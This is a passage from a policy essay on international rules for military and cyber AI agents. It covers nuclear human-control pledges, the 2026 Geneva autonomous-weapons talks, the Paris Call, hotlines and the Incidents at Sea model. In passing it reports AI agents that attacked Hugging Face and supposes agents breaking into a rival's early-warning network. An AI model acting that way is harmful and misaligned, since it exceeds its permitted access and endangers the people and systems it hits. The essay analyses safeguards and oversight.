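On nuclear weapons, governments have made more specific promises. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have stated that people will stay in control of decisions to use them. North Korea and Israel have not. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet updated in July 2026, collects their statements:

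| State | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2026) | A human "in the loop", in all cases | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use |
| Britain and France (2022, with the United States) | "human control and involvement" | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on use |
| China (2024, with the United States) | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
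| Russia (2026) | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | The whole field of nuclear weapons |
| India (2026) | "will remain under human control" | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" and urges others to endorse it | Decisions on use |

The American, British and French wording is the broadest because it covers the information that leads to a decision. China's joint statement with the United States covers only the decision, and a US law covers only how the president's decision is carried out. Pakistan's statement reads more as support for a principle than as a promise about its own weapons. It also uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which Russia doesn't want in international agreements because international law doesn't define it.

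None of these statements rules out AI advice to the people who decide. Even the broadest requires only that a person be involved in producing the information. Jensen and colleagues point out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers. If an agent summarised the warning data and drafted three options but left out the option to wait, a president who picked one of the three would still satisfy every pledge in the table. Petrov was useful in 1983 because he doubted the detector's warning, but a person who sees only a model's summary may have nothing to compare it with.

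The pledges also don't mention agents that could cause a nuclear crisis without controlling a weapon, for instance by breaking into a rival's early-warning network. The fact sheet finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on enforcing the principle.

The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses the joint American and Chinese statement as "low-hanging fruit", since leaders were never likely to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the principle of human control necessary but "woefully insufficient". Both criticisms are fair, but even an easy promise can help if a future leader comes under pressure to break it.

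### Geneva postpones the hardest question

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its 128 member states told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states will not decide whether the instrument is binding until the text is finished.

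**Supporters of a treaty**, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, wanted negotiations on a binding protocol. They argued that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), the seven countries had asked for 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador then suggested 15 days in each of two years, with a draft by 2028.

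The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing NPR and Politico, reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

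The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this weakened the text. By Friday night, the proposed protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, the draft called only for states to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

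Løvold favours a treaty and regards the result as a failure, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had asked for binding rules within a year. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate them. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward". The experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

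Even a strong treaty would leave out most of the agents that governments use today, because the talks concern weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The Pentagon's Agent Network wouldn't meet that definition because it gives options to commanders, who then decide. An agent that breaks into foreign computers probably wouldn't either.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, published on 9 November 2026, deals more directly with incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, have mechanisms for shutting systems down, and allow outside testing "where appropriate". In the text, which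 the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they also accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

Hugging Face spent a week not knowing whose agents had attacked it, and fast alerts could have shortened that time. If Hugging Face had sent the leaked credentials to every major developer on the first day, OpenAI could have searched for them in its agents' files. Alerts would not have helped any earlier, because OpenAI's staff had not yet grasped how serious their agents' behaviour was.

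The French safety group CeSIA criticised the Call as too weak. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that President Macron said participants in the Paris talks had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, but the phrase "where appropriate" leaves room to avoid them.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, which may matter more than the wording. If American agents broke into a Chinese ministry, neither government would have promised to alert the other.

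### Hotlines, notices and marks

Rivals that can't agree on limits may still agree on ways to avoid misunderstanding each other. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures. They are usually voluntary, and most have long been used with ships, missiles and aircraft.

A hotline lets one government tell another that an attack was an accident or that a third party had hijacked its agent. Russia and the United States agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear risk centres for messages about cyber incidents. Since 2024, the UN has also kept a directory of cyber contacts in member states, so a ministry attacked by a foreign company's agents might know whom to call. But these channels only work if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

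Notification means announcing an unusual activity before it starts. A government could warn others that it was about to test cyber agents with internet access, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July, and give the addresses the agents would use. The warning must reach the people and automated systems monitoring for such activity. In January 1995 Norway told Russia about a scientific rocket launch, but the notice didn't reach the radar crews. They reported a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

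Marking shows others that a machine is autonomous. A ship could display a distinctive light or send a radio code, and software could carry an agent identifier. A mark could also warn that the machine will return fire without human approval. But it might encourage attacks, because destroying a machine kills nobody. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing about 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The lack of a crew made the attack less risky for Iran, but it also gave Trump a reason for restraint.

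### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an agreement on how autonomous ships, aircraft and other military machines should behave near each other. They model it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972.

In the 1960s the American and Soviet navies followed each other closely, flew low over each other's ships and practised attacks on them. In May 1967 Soviet ships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* twice in two days. The 1972 agreement required crews to keep out of each other's way, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side. Each navy also had to give several days' notice of dangerous exercises, but the agreement didn't limit the number or type of ships. The two navies met every year to go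 through complaints, mostly out of public view.

Most people who have studied the agreement think it worked. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and Sean Lynn-Jones's *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* reached a similar view the same year. But much of the evidence comes from officials who helped run the agreement. Relations between the two countries were also improving when they signed it, and the Soviet navy was becoming an ocean-going fleet with more of its own ships to protect. The agreement probably reduced clashes, but nobody can separate its effect from these other changes.

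The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not end incidents between their forces. The agreement had no rules for submerged submarines, and in March 1984 a Soviet one collided with the American aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement also failed to prevent an incident over the Black Sea in March 2023, when, according to the Pentagon, a Russian fighter struck an American drone. Russia denied the contact.

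A similar arrangement with China has had less success. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015. In October 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The rules help when both sides want to avoid accidents, but they do little when one side takes risks on purpose to push the other away.

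An agreement for autonomous systems could copy the best parts of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It might ban machines from aiming weapons at each other, set a minimum distance between them, and require each side to explain unusual behaviour afterwards. A machine would follow such rules more consistently than a reckless captain, but it might also follow them when a good captain would make an exception. For agents on computer networks, the nearest equivalent would be a list of systems to leave alone, such as hospitals and nuclear early warning, with regular meetings between cyber agencies. These meetings would be harder than the navies' because agencies often can't tell whose agent was responsible for an incident, while a captain could usually see whose ship had come too close.

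### Software that changes after an inspection

Limits on autonomy in weapons are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count and which take months or years to build. Suppose foreign inspectors confirm that an armed drone needs a person's approval before it fires. A software update could remove the approval step from the whole fleet that night. Inspectors could detect the change by comparing the software's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version, but only on drones they could reach at the time. Few armed forces would let a rival examine their targeting software anyway, because the rival could learn how to fool it.

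One response is to regulate what machines do instead of what they contain, as the 1972 agreement did. Each navy could see a breach for itself, so no inspector had to come aboard. This approach suits ships and aircraft better than cyber agents, whose owners may be hard to identify. Another response is to choose limits whose breach would leave physical evidence. A ban on nuclear-armed drones, for example, would be easier to check than a ban on certain code, though outsiders might still not know what a drone was carrying.

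The other weakness is that hotlines are slow. Agents that answer each other every ten seconds would reach their 20th reply in under four minutes, when officials may still be looking for an interpreter for the call.

Governments can slow their agents down by requiring a person's approval before an agent acts outside its own network. An agent under attack could still block traffic, disconnect machines and save evidence at full speed. If approval took ten minutes on each side, the 20th reply would come after 3 hours and 20 minutes. If only one side adopted the rule, it would still take about 1 hour and 40 minutes, because the faster agent would have to wait for the slower one's replies. A government could therefore gain most of the time it needs without a treaty, though the rule wouldn't slow a rival that meant to attack anyway.

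Waiting can also do harm. An intruder may delete evidence or move to another network in those ten minutes, and a ship can't wait that long to shoot down an incoming missile. Delay is easiest to justify for retaliation, which seldom has to be immediate.

Human approval is a weak safeguard when the person approving has too little time or poor information. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Soldiers could have held fire, but the system had wrongly identified both planes as missiles, and the crews had very little time to question this. A person approving a retaliatory cyberattack would need evidence of who was responsible, some of it from a source other than the agent recommending the attack.

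### The case against binding limits

A serious argument against binding limits is that a government that cheats on a ban keeps a capability its compliant opponents give up. Cheating is easy to hide with software. Countries with a free press, independent courts and public budgets are more likely to be caught, so a treaty may restrain them more. A ban written too early could also rule out weapons that turn out to be more accurate and kill fewer civilians.

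Recent withdrawals from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines give this argument some support. Russia never joined the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they no longer wanted to be without a weapon that Russia could use against them.

The bargaining theory described earlier suggests that the danger of secret cheating depends on how much the cheat gains, because a hidden advantage rules out a deal only if it exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If those losses equal 20 per cent of the prize, a state that secretly breaks a limit and raises its chance of winning by 15 percentage points can still reach a deal with its rival, but if cheating raises its chance by 25 points, the two may fight. Limits on abilities that could decide a war therefore need stronger verification than limits that offer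 a cheat only a small advantage.

The argument is weakest for rules that protect the side obeying them. A state that keeps people in control of its nuclear weapons lowers the risk of starting a war by mistake, whether or not its rival does the same. A strict rule against automatic retaliation protects a government from attacking an innocent country because someone hijacked that country's agent. A government can adopt both rules on its own, although it would be safer if its rivals adopted them too.
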